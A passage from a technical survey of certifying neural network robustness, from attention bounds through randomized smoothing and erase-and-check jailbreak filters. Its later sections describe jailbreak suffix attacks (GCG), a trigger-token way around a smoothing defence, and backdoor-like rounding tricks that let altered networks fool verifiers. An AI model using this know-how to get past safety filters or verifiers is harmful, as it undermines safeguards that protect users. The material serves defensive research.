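| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 6/6 = 1 |

The exact minimum is 0.75. A verifier that bounds each weight separately gets a range of 0.2 to 0.5 for every weight, which only guarantees that the sum is at least 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. Requiring the weights to add up to one raises this bound to 0.7, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But no permitted scores produce those weights, because if the first weight is 0.5, the other two must both be 0.25.

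To prove this, let $\rho$ be the true minimum. Then $\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\,y_j$ is never negative, and it equals zero at the minimum. Each term depends on only one token, so each $y_j$ can be chosen separately. The term is smallest when $y_j$ is as large as possible if $c_j$ is below $\rho$, and as small as possible if $c_j$ is above $\rho$. In the example, $\rho = 0.75$ gives $-0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1 + 1.25 \times 1 = 0$.

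With 128 tokens, the theorem reduces the candidates to check from $2^{128}$ combinations of extreme scores to 129. It also means that a sound method can give a better bound only if it uses information beyond the coefficients and score ranges, such as the fact that two scores rise together.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this step to CROWN and tested it on small networks that process images of handwritten digits as a sequence of patches, one token per patch. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that each version certified.

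| Task | Radius | CROWN | With the exact softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Two digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Two digits, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Two digits, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large when the network only distinguishes 0 from 1, but the verifier still certifies almost nothing with all ten digits at radius 0.03.

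The gains were smaller for a full transformer block, in which a feedforward step follows attention. One such network classified 70.8% of images correctly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. At radius 0.02, CROWN certified 5.6% of all images, and a hybrid that takes the better of the two bounds for each rival class certified 14.0%. On some very small attention blocks, the exact softmax certified 62.5% of cases in well under a second each, while branch and bound certified 50.0% with up to ten minutes per case. All these networks have a single block and no layer normalisation.

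For the ten-digit network at radius 0.03, the average lower bound on the margin rose from −30.8 to −7.4, which is still far below zero. Either the bound is still very loose or the network is fragile, and we can't tell which from this number alone.

### Why a single head is already hard

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) works out how far such a bound can be from the true value for one attention head with fixed weights. Each token's vector can vary within a given set, and the goal is to find the largest value the head's output can reach in a chosen direction.

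The problem is easy if the query is fixed. Each score then depends on only one token. Let $h_j$ be token $j$'s value in the chosen direction. The output can reach a level $\lambda$ exactly when some permitted input makes

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \;\ge\; 0$$

Each term again depends on one token, so a program can maximise the terms separately, check the sign of the total and adjust $\lambda$ until the total is zero. This resembles the proof of the threshold theorem, but this method lets a token's score and value vary together, so the answer is exact for the head itself, not just for a set of score ranges. On GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, the calculation took a median of 0.13 seconds per case.

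If the query varies too, it appears in every score and the terms no longer separate. Ataei proved that the problem is then NP-hard even with two tokens, one of which supplies the query, when each coordinate of their vectors can vary within its own interval. A simplified version of the construction shows why. Take any graph, meaning a set of nodes joined by edges. Give the query's token a coordinate $u_e$ for every edge and the other token a coordinate $w_n$ for every node, all between −1 and 1. Then choose the head's weights so that the score between the two tokens is

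$$s = \sum_{e = (m,n)} u_e\,(w_m - w_n)$$

The score is largest when every coordinate is either −1 or 1. The signs of the $w_n$ divide the nodes into two groups. With the best choice of $u_e$, an edge adds 2 to the score if it joins the two groups and 0 if it doesn't. The largest score is therefore twice the largest number of edges that can join the two groups. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can do so, so the largest score is 4. Finding a division with the most joining edges, called the largest cut, is NP-hard for general graphs. Because the head's output rises with the score, finding the head's exact worst case is at least as hard.

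Good approximations are also hard to guarantee. Ataei showed that once the score can vary over a moderate range (between 1.12 and 2 units wide), no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP. The softmax does not cause this hardness, since the values in this construction are fixed and the output is a simple increasing function of one score. As with ReLU networks, these results concern the worst case, and trained heads may be easier. The results also depend on each coordinate varying independently. Ataei leaves open how hard the general problem is when each vector varies within a ball.

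The single-head problem can also be solved exactly if each token comes from a short list, such as a word's synonyms, by solving one fixed-query problem for each possible query. But in a full model, neither easy case holds much beyond the first layer. After one attention step, the vector at the query's position varies with the tokens it attended to, and the number of possible vectors multiplies with every word that can change.

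### Second-order bounds on GPT-2

For the hard case, Ataei computes an upper bound with a conic program, which is like a linear program but also allows certain curved constraints. The program uses a separate variable for each product, such as an attention weight times the change in its token's vector, and constrains these variables with conditions that all actual products satisfy. These conditions limit how far the program can combine a token's highest weight with its most favourable value when the two never occur together.

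The bound is accurate to second order. If each token's vector can move by up to $\rho$, the head's output moves by an amount roughly proportional to $\rho$. The gap between the bound and the true worst case is at most a constant times $\rho^2$. Halving $\rho$ roughly halves the movement and quarters the gap, so the bound becomes nearly exact for small perturbations. With a first-order method, the gap only halves, so it stays the same fraction of the movement.

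Ataei tested this on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short prompts. The table gives the median gap as a percentage of the output's actual range when the head attends to five tokens and all of them, including the query, vary. The perturbation size is a percentage of the length of each token's vector.

| Perturbation | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
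| 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic bound was tighter than CROWN's in every case Ataei compared, typically by a factor of four to twenty. With a fixed query, where the exact answer is available, CROWN's gap was four to five times as large as the conic bound's. CROWN also behaved like a second-order method in practice, although nobody has proved that it is one, so the two differ mainly in the size of the constant.

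The tighter bound takes far longer to compute. Its median time per case was 22 seconds with five tokens and 382 seconds with thirteen, while CROWN took at most a few hundredths of a second with five. The tighter bound also loosens quickly as the perturbation grows, because GPT-2's scores are very sensitive to changes in the vectors. At a 1% perturbation, with five to thirteen tokens, the gap was within 10% of the output's range in only 37% of cases.

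Each of these certificates covers one head and assumes a limit on how far the vectors entering it can move. For a head in the tenth layer, that limit would have to come from bounds on the nine layers before it.

### From one head to a block

Ataei also examined why linear bound propagation loses so much precision, and layer normalisation gives the clearest example. GPT-2 small uses vectors with 768 entries. Suppose a vector can move by a total straight-line distance of $\rho$. If one entry moves the full distance, the others can't move at all. The curved part of the variance, which comes from squaring these changes, is therefore at most $\rho^2/768$. A verifier that bounds each squared entry separately allows nearly all of them to move the full distance at once, so its bound is $767\rho^2/768$, which is 767 times too large.

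Better slopes can't fix this, because the loss comes from handling the operations one at a time. The planes for products have the same limitation. At $q = k = 0$ in the earlier example, every choice of $\alpha$ gives a lower bound of −1, although the product is 0. The gains that Liu and colleagues measured probably come from tilting the planes towards the inputs that matter and from passing narrower ranges to later layers.

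To measure the loss in a trained model, Ataei isolated the curved part of the response of whole GPT-2 blocks by subtracting the best linear approximation at the original input. The theory predicted that handling operations one at a time would overestimate this part by a median factor of 140 (range 33 to 722). For perturbations of up to 0.1%, CROWN's bounds were 1.26 to 2.34 times the predicted size.

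A verifier has to bound these curved parts to certify a computation that runs through several blocks, and GPT-2 small has twelve blocks. Ataei suggests that treating a block's operations jointly, as the conic program does within a head, could recover much of the lost precision, but no method yet does this for a whole block.

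## Model size, context length and computer arithmetic

A frontier model has more parameters and layers than the transformers in these experiments, processes much longer texts, feeds its own output back in as input and often uses only some of its weights for each token. It also computes with rounded numbers, while most proofs assume exact ones.

### Depth

The slack in interval bounds compounds from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which every layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Two such layers in a row return $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, so inputs between −1 and 1 produce outputs between −2 and 2. Interval bounds double in width at every layer, so they give −4 to 4, which is twice as wide as the true range. After twenty layers they are 1,024 times as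 wide as the true range.

Linear bounds are exact in this example, but in a real network they lose precision at nonlinear steps, and small losses compound quickly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the ranges that CROWN computes for middle layers with plain intervals to save memory. In digit classifiers with 256 units per layer, this barely changed the output bounds with two layers, but shifted them by about 4 to 6 with four layers and by more than 700 with six.

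Tighter methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a relative of the zonotope method to synthetic transformers with up to 265,000 parameters. At the largest size, the output ranges were 79.5% narrower than with intervals, but they were still 233 wide on average, and computing them took about 54 seconds per input. A verifier can prove little from ranges that wide unless the scores differ by hundreds.

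### Memory and text length

CROWN computes a row of coefficients for every unit it bounds, with one entry for each input. In GPT-2 small, a feedforward layer has 3,072 units per token, and each token enters the network as a vector of 768 numbers. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model can read, the coefficients for one such layer form a table with 3.1 million rows and 790,000 columns, which takes up about 10 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the size of the table. A verifier can save memory by computing the rows in batches, but this takes more time.

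Adding processors has limited benefits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the work between two graphics processors. Dividing both the weights and the coefficients halved peak memory, but that version needed intervals and lost precision. Dividing only the weights left every bound unchanged and cut peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

During branch and bound, dividing the weights saved no memory, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each unit in each open case. One classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1.5 gigabytes for its slopes. An image transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed a gigabyte in total.

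### Generation and routing

When a language model always picks the highest-scoring token, a small change to the input has no effect on the text as long as the margin stays positive. Once a rival token overtakes the winner, every later step runs on a different text. A certificate for a whole answer therefore needs a positive margin at every token, or the verifier has to follow every possible continuation. If any of three tokens could win at each of 20 positions, there are about 3.5 billion continuations. (Methods that explore the tree of possible outputs and bound the probability of a bad one already run on models with 70 billion parameters.)

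Checking every possible input is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that if a verifier treats the model as a black box, the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the length of the text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of just ten tokens. The paper concludes that verification has to use structured sets of inputs, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

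Mixture-of-experts models add discontinuities inside the network. In each layer, a small router scores several feedforward networks, called experts, and runs only the top scorers for each token. Suppose expert A outputs 1, expert B outputs −1, and the router picks A when $x > 0$ and B otherwise. An arbitrarily small change in $x$ that crosses this boundary then changes the output by 2.

A ReLU also has two cases, but they agree where they meet, so the error from treating them together shrinks as the perturbation set does. With a router, the error stays at 2 however small the set is. The verifier must either prove that the router's choice can't change or bound each choice separately. If two experts are nearly tied in each of 60 layers, a single token gives $2^{60}$ (about $10^{18}$) combinations.

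### A network with two billion parameters

Some architectures avoid part of this trouble. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the margin has Lipschitz constant $L$, it can fall by at most $L\epsilon$ within a distance $\epsilon$, so the certificate holds whenever

$$m(x) > L\epsilon$$

Once the network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is known, a certificate takes only one run of the network. But the usual bound on $L$ is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of more than 3,000.

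Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built image classifiers from rotations, reflections, shifts that move features to neighbouring positions, and absolute values, none of which increases distances. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants therefore stays at one however deep the network is, which let them certify networks with one and two billion parameters.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two-billion-parameter network classified 57.0% of images correctly, and 41.2% were both correct and certified at a straight-line distance of 36/255. A second version, trained for a distance of 1, classified 41.0% correctly, and 22.4% were both correct and certified at that distance. Even the larger distance is small, since spreading it evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image changes each value by less than one 8-bit step. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed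 80% accuracy, so certification involves a large loss of accuracy, although the certified share was still rising with the network's width.

LipNeXt contains no attention because Hu and colleagues found no straightforward way to control attention's Lipschitz constant. Forcing the constant down may also make attention less useful. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, such limits prevent a head from concentrating sharply on one token, which models need to do to carry out algorithms.

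### Contexts of any length

State-space models such as Mamba read tokens one at a time and keep a state of fixed size, so a certificate need not become more expensive as the text grows. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, worked out when intervals stay useful on such models. Each entry of the state follows

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad 0 \le a_t < 1$$

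where $a_t$ sets how much of the old state survives and $u_t$ is what the new token adds. If the interval for $h_{t-1}$ has centre $c$ and radius $r$, the next radius is

$$r' = a_{\text{high}}\,r + a_{\text{rad}}\,|c| + u_{\text{rad}}$$

Here $a_{\text{high}}$ is the largest possible value of $a_t$, and $a_{\text{rad}}$ and $u_{\text{rad}}$ are the radii of the intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$. If $a_t$ is fixed at 0.9 and $u_t$ is uncertain by 0.01, the radius approaches $0.01/(1 - 0.9) = 0.1$ but never exceeds it, even after a million tokens, and a verifier can compute that limit directly.

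This works for Mamba, minGRU (a simplified recurrent network) and S4D layers with real-valued decay. In those layers, the step from one token to the next adds no looseness beyond that already in the intervals for $a_t$ and $u_t$.

Layers with complex-valued decay rotate the state, which makes interval bounds loose. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each step turns a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. The interval bound has to enclose the tilted square in a larger upright one, so it grows by about 20% per step despite the shrinkage. After 100 tokens it is 200 million times as wide as the input perturbation, although the state never moves by more than five times the perturbation. Using discs as bounds avoids this problem because rotation doesn't change a disc's shape.

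Intervals became useless within a few dozen tokens on LSTMs and GRUs, the older gated recurrent networks. CROWN still gave good bounds at a distance of 64 tokens but took nearly three minutes to compute each one. The result does not apply to transformers, because attention keeps vectors for every earlier token instead of a fixed-size state.

The most useful certificate covers a passage repeated any number of times before a document, even if each copy has different word substitutions. Xie and Alanwar tested it on two-layer models that classify film reviews. With ordinary training, the certificate covered at most 0.5% of reviews, even for very small perturbations. A minGRU-type model trained specifically for certification classified 83.7% of reviews correctly, and the certificate covered 72.2%.

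That training also limited how long the model could retain information, and after 4,096 further tokens the state held no detectable trace of the review. Robustness to earlier text is easy to achieve when the model doesn't retain that text. When the context could be any sequence drawn from 8 or 64 different tokens, the method certified nothing.

### Rounding and the order of sums

A verifier can be sound for the network as a mathematical function and still be wrong about the program that runs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity explain this with short sums in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers just above $2^{24}$ are two apart, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, or if the subtraction comes first, it gives 1. The order in which a computer adds up a long sum depends on the hardware, the software library and how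 many inputs the computer processes at once.

Szász and colleagues hid sums whose results depend on how the computer carries them out in digit classifiers, and used those results to switch the networks' behaviour. On one graphics processor, a classifier was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one. Every verifier they tested, including β-CROWN, missed at least two of the five altered networks. The researchers suggest fixing the order of operations, the precision and the rounding in deployment, and having the verifier follow exactly the same steps.

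### Bugs in the certifier

The verifier's code can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that a published program that certifies outputs using Lipschitz constants underestimated those constants for layers with very small weights. They repeatedly halved the weights of one layer of an ordinary digit classifier and doubled those of the next, and the program then certified the classifier as robust at a distance of 1.58 on 98.42% of test images. Attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. A second bug led the program to certify any output whose scores were all equal.

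They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code never certifies a non-robust output. The proof is manageable because it concerns a short program that checks outputs, and its length doesn't depend on the size of the network. The program first computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants, which took 17 minutes for a digit classifier and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Checking each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The share of images it certified was at most 0.3 percentage points lower than the unverified program's.

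Tobler and colleagues avoided rounding inside the certifier by using exact fractions. Their proof still assumes that the network itself runs in real arithmetic.

### Counterexamples and a repair

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests whether floating-point rounding can invalidate certificates in practice. Lipschitz bounds are usually loose, but the slack does not always absorb the rounding. For each of three ordinary 32-bit classifiers, Murray found 30 inputs that a Dafny-verified certifier approved although the running network classified a neighbour differently. These failures occurred only at distances between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search through the test images found none at the distances people normally certify.

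An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit numbers just below a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases small differences. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images now had a misclassified neighbour within the certified distance. The same change broke 204 certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

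Murray's repair adds a bound on the rounding error to the certificate:

$$\hat m(x) - L\epsilon - (E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}) > 0$$

Here $\hat m(x)$ is the margin that the computer actually calculates. $E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds its rounding error at the original input, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ does so for every input within $\epsilon$. The errors come from a layer-by-layer calculation,

$$D_\ell = \alpha_\ell D_{\ell-1} + \beta_\ell$$

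in which $\alpha_\ell$ is how much layer $\ell$ can magnify earlier errors and $\beta_\ell$ is the new error it adds. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format. The new certifier rejected every known false certificate and took a few milliseconds per input. It also cut the 19-hour preparation for CIFAR-10 to 19.5 seconds.

The repair lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of six models. On the sixth, a CIFAR-10 model, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network raised it to 33.0%. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10 because its images are long vectors compared with the certified distance, so their rounding errors are larger relative to the change being certified. Network size was not the cause, since a handwriting classifier with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 points.

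The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Its bounds are useful only if the number of terms in each sum, multiplied by the relative rounding error of one operation, is well below one. That product reaches one at 2,048 terms in float16 and at 256 terms in bfloat16, which is common in AI training. Large language models add up thousands of terms at a time. Many chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, which should reduce the error considerably. Murray's theory doesn't yet cover such chips, because it assumes that they round every operation separately in a single format.

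### Are weights intractable?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argued that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that proofs that treat its floating-point numbers as real numbers are "completely irrelevant". The largest-scale results for several kinds of method help to test the first objection. These results all concern the network itself, without any protective wrapper.

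| Method | Network | Parameters | Perturbation | Share certified | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of one (Hu and colleagues) | ImageNet classifier | 2 billion | distance 1 | 22.4% | one run of the network |
| Branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 | up to about 20 minutes |
| Branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | image transformers | 76,000 | 3,072 pixel values | 123 of 200 | up to about 2 minutes |
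| Lipschitz bound with rounding (Murray) | particle-physics classifier | 4.2 million | distance 0.1 | 59.1% | a few milliseconds |
| Lipschitz bound verified in Dafny (Tobler and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 classifier | 1.8 million | distance 0.141 | 36.0% | 8 milliseconds |
| Intervals, any number of copies (Xie and Alanwar) | two-layer text classifier | width 64 | word substitutions | 72.2% | under a second |

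The Lipschitz rows count only inputs that the network also classifies correctly. The α,β-CROWN times are averages implied by the competition's usual limit of six hours per benchmark.

The two-billion-parameter network shows that size alone does not make certification impossible. But its designers chose every operation to keep the proof simple, and it only classifies images. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still holds for existing language models. Proofs about complete text transformers have reached TinyBERT (about 14.5 million parameters), where they cover small changes to one word's vector. No method in the table has certified a network with a mixture-of-experts router.

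The objection that certificates assume real-number arithmetic is too strong as stated. For ordinary 32-bit classifiers, Murray found no failures at useful distances, and the repaired certificate covers rounding explicitly. The objection remains serious for the 16-bit formats that large models use, for hardware that changes the order of additions, and for cases where the person relying on the proof can't trust the supplier of the weights.

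### Faster hardware and AI-written proofs

AI already reduces the effort this work takes. Murray developed the theory, its machine-checked proofs and the certifier with Claude Code and ChatGPT. The proof assistant Rocq checks every step of the proofs, so a reader doesn't have to trust the AI's reasoning, only that the definitions, assumptions and final theorem are the right ones. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python, which Murray tested and audited but did not formally verify.

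Easier proof-writing and faster computers don't by themselves tighten a loose bound. CROWN gives essentially the same bound for a network on a slow machine as on a fast one. Branch and bound can use extra computation to tighten the bound, but in the worst case a machine a thousand times as fast can split only about ten more units. AI could help more by finding better relaxations, or architectures that combine attention with small Lipschitz constants.

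Some images cannot be certified because the network is not robust on them. On CIFAR-10, the real-arithmetic method certified 46.1% of test images, and Murray's attacks showed that at least 33.4% were not robust. A better method could certify at most another 20.5%, and a developer would have to change the network to certify more.

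## Certificates gained by wrapping the model

The verifiers described so far analyze a network's weights, and their bounds loosen as networks grow. Other certificates treat the network as a black box and rely on a wrapper around it, which may, for example, run the network on many altered copies of an input or reject some of its answers. The proof depends only on how the wrapper uses the network's outputs, so the network can be any size.

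Such a certificate covers the wrapped system, not the model inside it, which remains as fragile as before. The guarantee doesn't apply when someone runs the model without the wrapper. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) makes this point about models with published weights, where an attacker can remove external filters. A safety case that relies on a wrapper therefore has to cover only access through the developer's own interface, and it fails if the weights leak.

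### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Write $f$ for the original classifier and let the noise $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big)$$

Suppose $f$ returns class A on noisy copies of $x$ with probability at least $p_A$, which is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ then returns A for every input within a straight-line distance of

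$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on $x$, so if an attacker moves $x$, the whole cloud moves with it. Of all the classifiers consistent with $p_A = 0.9$, the worst for this move has a flat boundary at right angles to it and puts every point beyond the boundary in the wrong class. Since 90% of the cloud lies on the near side, the boundary is 0.64 from $x$. After a move of 0.3, $x$ is 0.34 from the boundary and A gets 75% of the vote. After a move of 0.64, the vote is tied.

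This argument uses nothing about $f$ except $p_A$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be increased without knowing more about $f$, because for any longer move, some classifier with the same $p_A$ would change its vote.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the most likely class and another 100,000 to get a lower bound on its probability, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to that class, the lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993, which limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit to only about $4.3\sigma$.

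More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p_A$, but it makes the pictures harder to classify. The table shows the best noise level for each distance on ImageNet.

| Certified distance | Noise $\sigma$ | Classified correctly | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

At distance 1, the 37% is well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues certified with their two-billion-parameter network. But their certificates have no chance of error from sampling and need one run of the network instead of 100,000.

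Answering without issuing a certificate takes less computation. With 100 copies per photograph, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also look for a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to even and forces the system to abstain, since the certificate protects only against wrong answers, and does so with high probability.

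Later work has found limits to the method but has not overturned the theorem. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions a line of negative results and notes that ordinary Gaussian noise can certify only ball-shaped regions.

### Smoothing for text

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, but Lee, Yuan and colleagues extended the guarantees to discrete inputs in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Their guarantees cover attackers who change a limited number of entries. Versions of smoothing for text randomly hide, delete or replace tokens.

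The proof for hiding tokens is short. Suppose a text has $N$ tokens, of which the wrapper shows the classifier a random $k$. If an attacker changes $r$ tokens, the chance that all of them are hidden is

$$\rho = \binom{N-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

When that happens, the classifier receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the winner's share of the vote by at most $1 - \rho$. With two classes, the certificate holds if

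$$p_A - (1 - \rho) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Suppose the wrapper shows the classifier 2 of 20 tokens at a time and the winner gets 95% of the vote. If the attacker changes five tokens, $\rho$ is 0.553, and the winner keeps at least 50.3%. Changing a sixth token lowers $\rho$ to 0.479, and the certificate fails. The classifier therefore has to be right in 95% of its votes while seeing only two tokens for each. This is possible when classifying the topic of a news article but much harder when classifying a subtle request.

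Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Llama-3-8B, an open-weight chat model, in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, with refusal and compliance as the two classes. They trained the model to cope with missing tokens and left the system prompt fully visible. They tested it against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a harmful suffix. The attack's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% when the wrapper kept 70% of the user's tokens.

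However, the certificates they report are wrong. Their theorem requires the winner's lead, $p_A - p_B$, to exceed $1 - 2\rho$, but their proof derives the stricter condition $2(1 - \rho)$, which matches the condition above when there are two classes. A classifier that refuses unless it receives a particular trigger word is a counterexample to the weaker condition. On a clean prompt of 20 tokens the vote is unanimous, and with 14 tokens shown in each copy, the theorem certifies the prompt against one changed token. But if the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the copies contain it and the vote flips.

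The proof's condition requires $\rho$ to exceed one half, so the wrapper must hide more than half the tokens to certify even a single change. The last column of this table applies that condition, assuming a unanimous vote. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | MMLU score | Median radius reported | Most changes the proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
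| 10% | 34.2% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 48.6% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 56.1% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 65.8% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 67.9% | 8 | 0 |

The drop in GCG's success rate is still a useful test result, but there is no certificate at the 70% setting that Cheng and colleagues recommend.

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly alters characters in copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are jailbroken. Its certificate has a different weakness, which is that it relies on an assumption about the attack. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the proof assumes that the attacker's suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. The guarantee does not cover suffixes that can still work after that many changes.

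Deleting tokens gives broader protection than hiding them, because it also covers attacks that change a text's length. If an attacker inserts a word and the wrapper deletes it, the original text remains. If the attacker substitutes a word, deleting that position from both versions makes them identical. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) proved a certificate for deletion rates that depend on the length of the text, since longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their words and still be classified correctly. On four language tasks, their method increased the median number of texts covered by a certificate by up to 30 orders of magnitude over earlier methods. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are ten million ways to substitute one token, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only four or five more edits.

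*CluCERT* (2025) criticises masking for damaging grammar and meaning, and instead filters the altered texts by clustering them. All these methods need a small set of possible outputs to vote on, so they can certify a topic label or a decision to refuse, but not the wording of a free-form answer.

### Erase-and-check

A safety filter has an advantage over a general classifier, which is that only one kind of error needs a guarantee. An attacker wants a harmful prompt to look safe and has little reason to make a safe prompt look harmful. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, used this to build a wrapper around a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The version for suffixes works as follows:

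1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt $P$, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the erased versions is then exactly $P$, so the wrapper blocks the prompt whatever the suffix contains. Kumar and colleagues proved that a majority vote over the same versions could not guarantee protection against suffixes longer than $d/2$.

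If the attacker can put the extra tokens elsewhere, the wrapper has to try more erasures. The table gives the number of filter runs for a 100-token input when the attacker can add up to 20 tokens per block, or 20 in total if they are scattered.

| Position of the added tokens | Filter runs |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Two blocks anywhere | over a million |
| Scattered anywhere | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ |

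Every run of the filter is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. If each run had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a text, the wrapper would block 2% of safe prompts in the suffix version and 84% in the version that handles one block anywhere in the prompt. Erasing words can also change what a prompt means, for instance by removing "not" from a question about how not to start a fire.

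In practice the errors were far from independent, and Kumar and colleagues got much better results. One of their filters was the chat model Llama 2. The other was DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on safe prompts, both whole and with tokens erased. With DistilBERT, the wrapper accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when checking for one block of up to 30 tokens, and took 0.3 seconds per prompt. For scattered tokens it accepted 99.2%, but took 28 seconds per prompt with a limit of six tokens. The prompts were short, averaging 14 tokens.

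The guaranteed detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts without any attack. That rate was 92% for Llama 2 on 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection, and 100% for DistilBERT on 120 AdvBench prompts it had not been trained on. Developers can therefore test the filter on harmful prompts without suffixes, and the proof extends the result to every possible suffix.

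The filter caught 120 test prompts in a row, but by the binomial bound this shows with 95% confidence only that it misses less than 2.5% of such prompts. The test prompts were also blunt requests of 8 to 33 tokens, such as asking for a bomb-making tutorial. If an attacker rewrites a request so that the filter misses it, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the attacker doesn't need a suffix.

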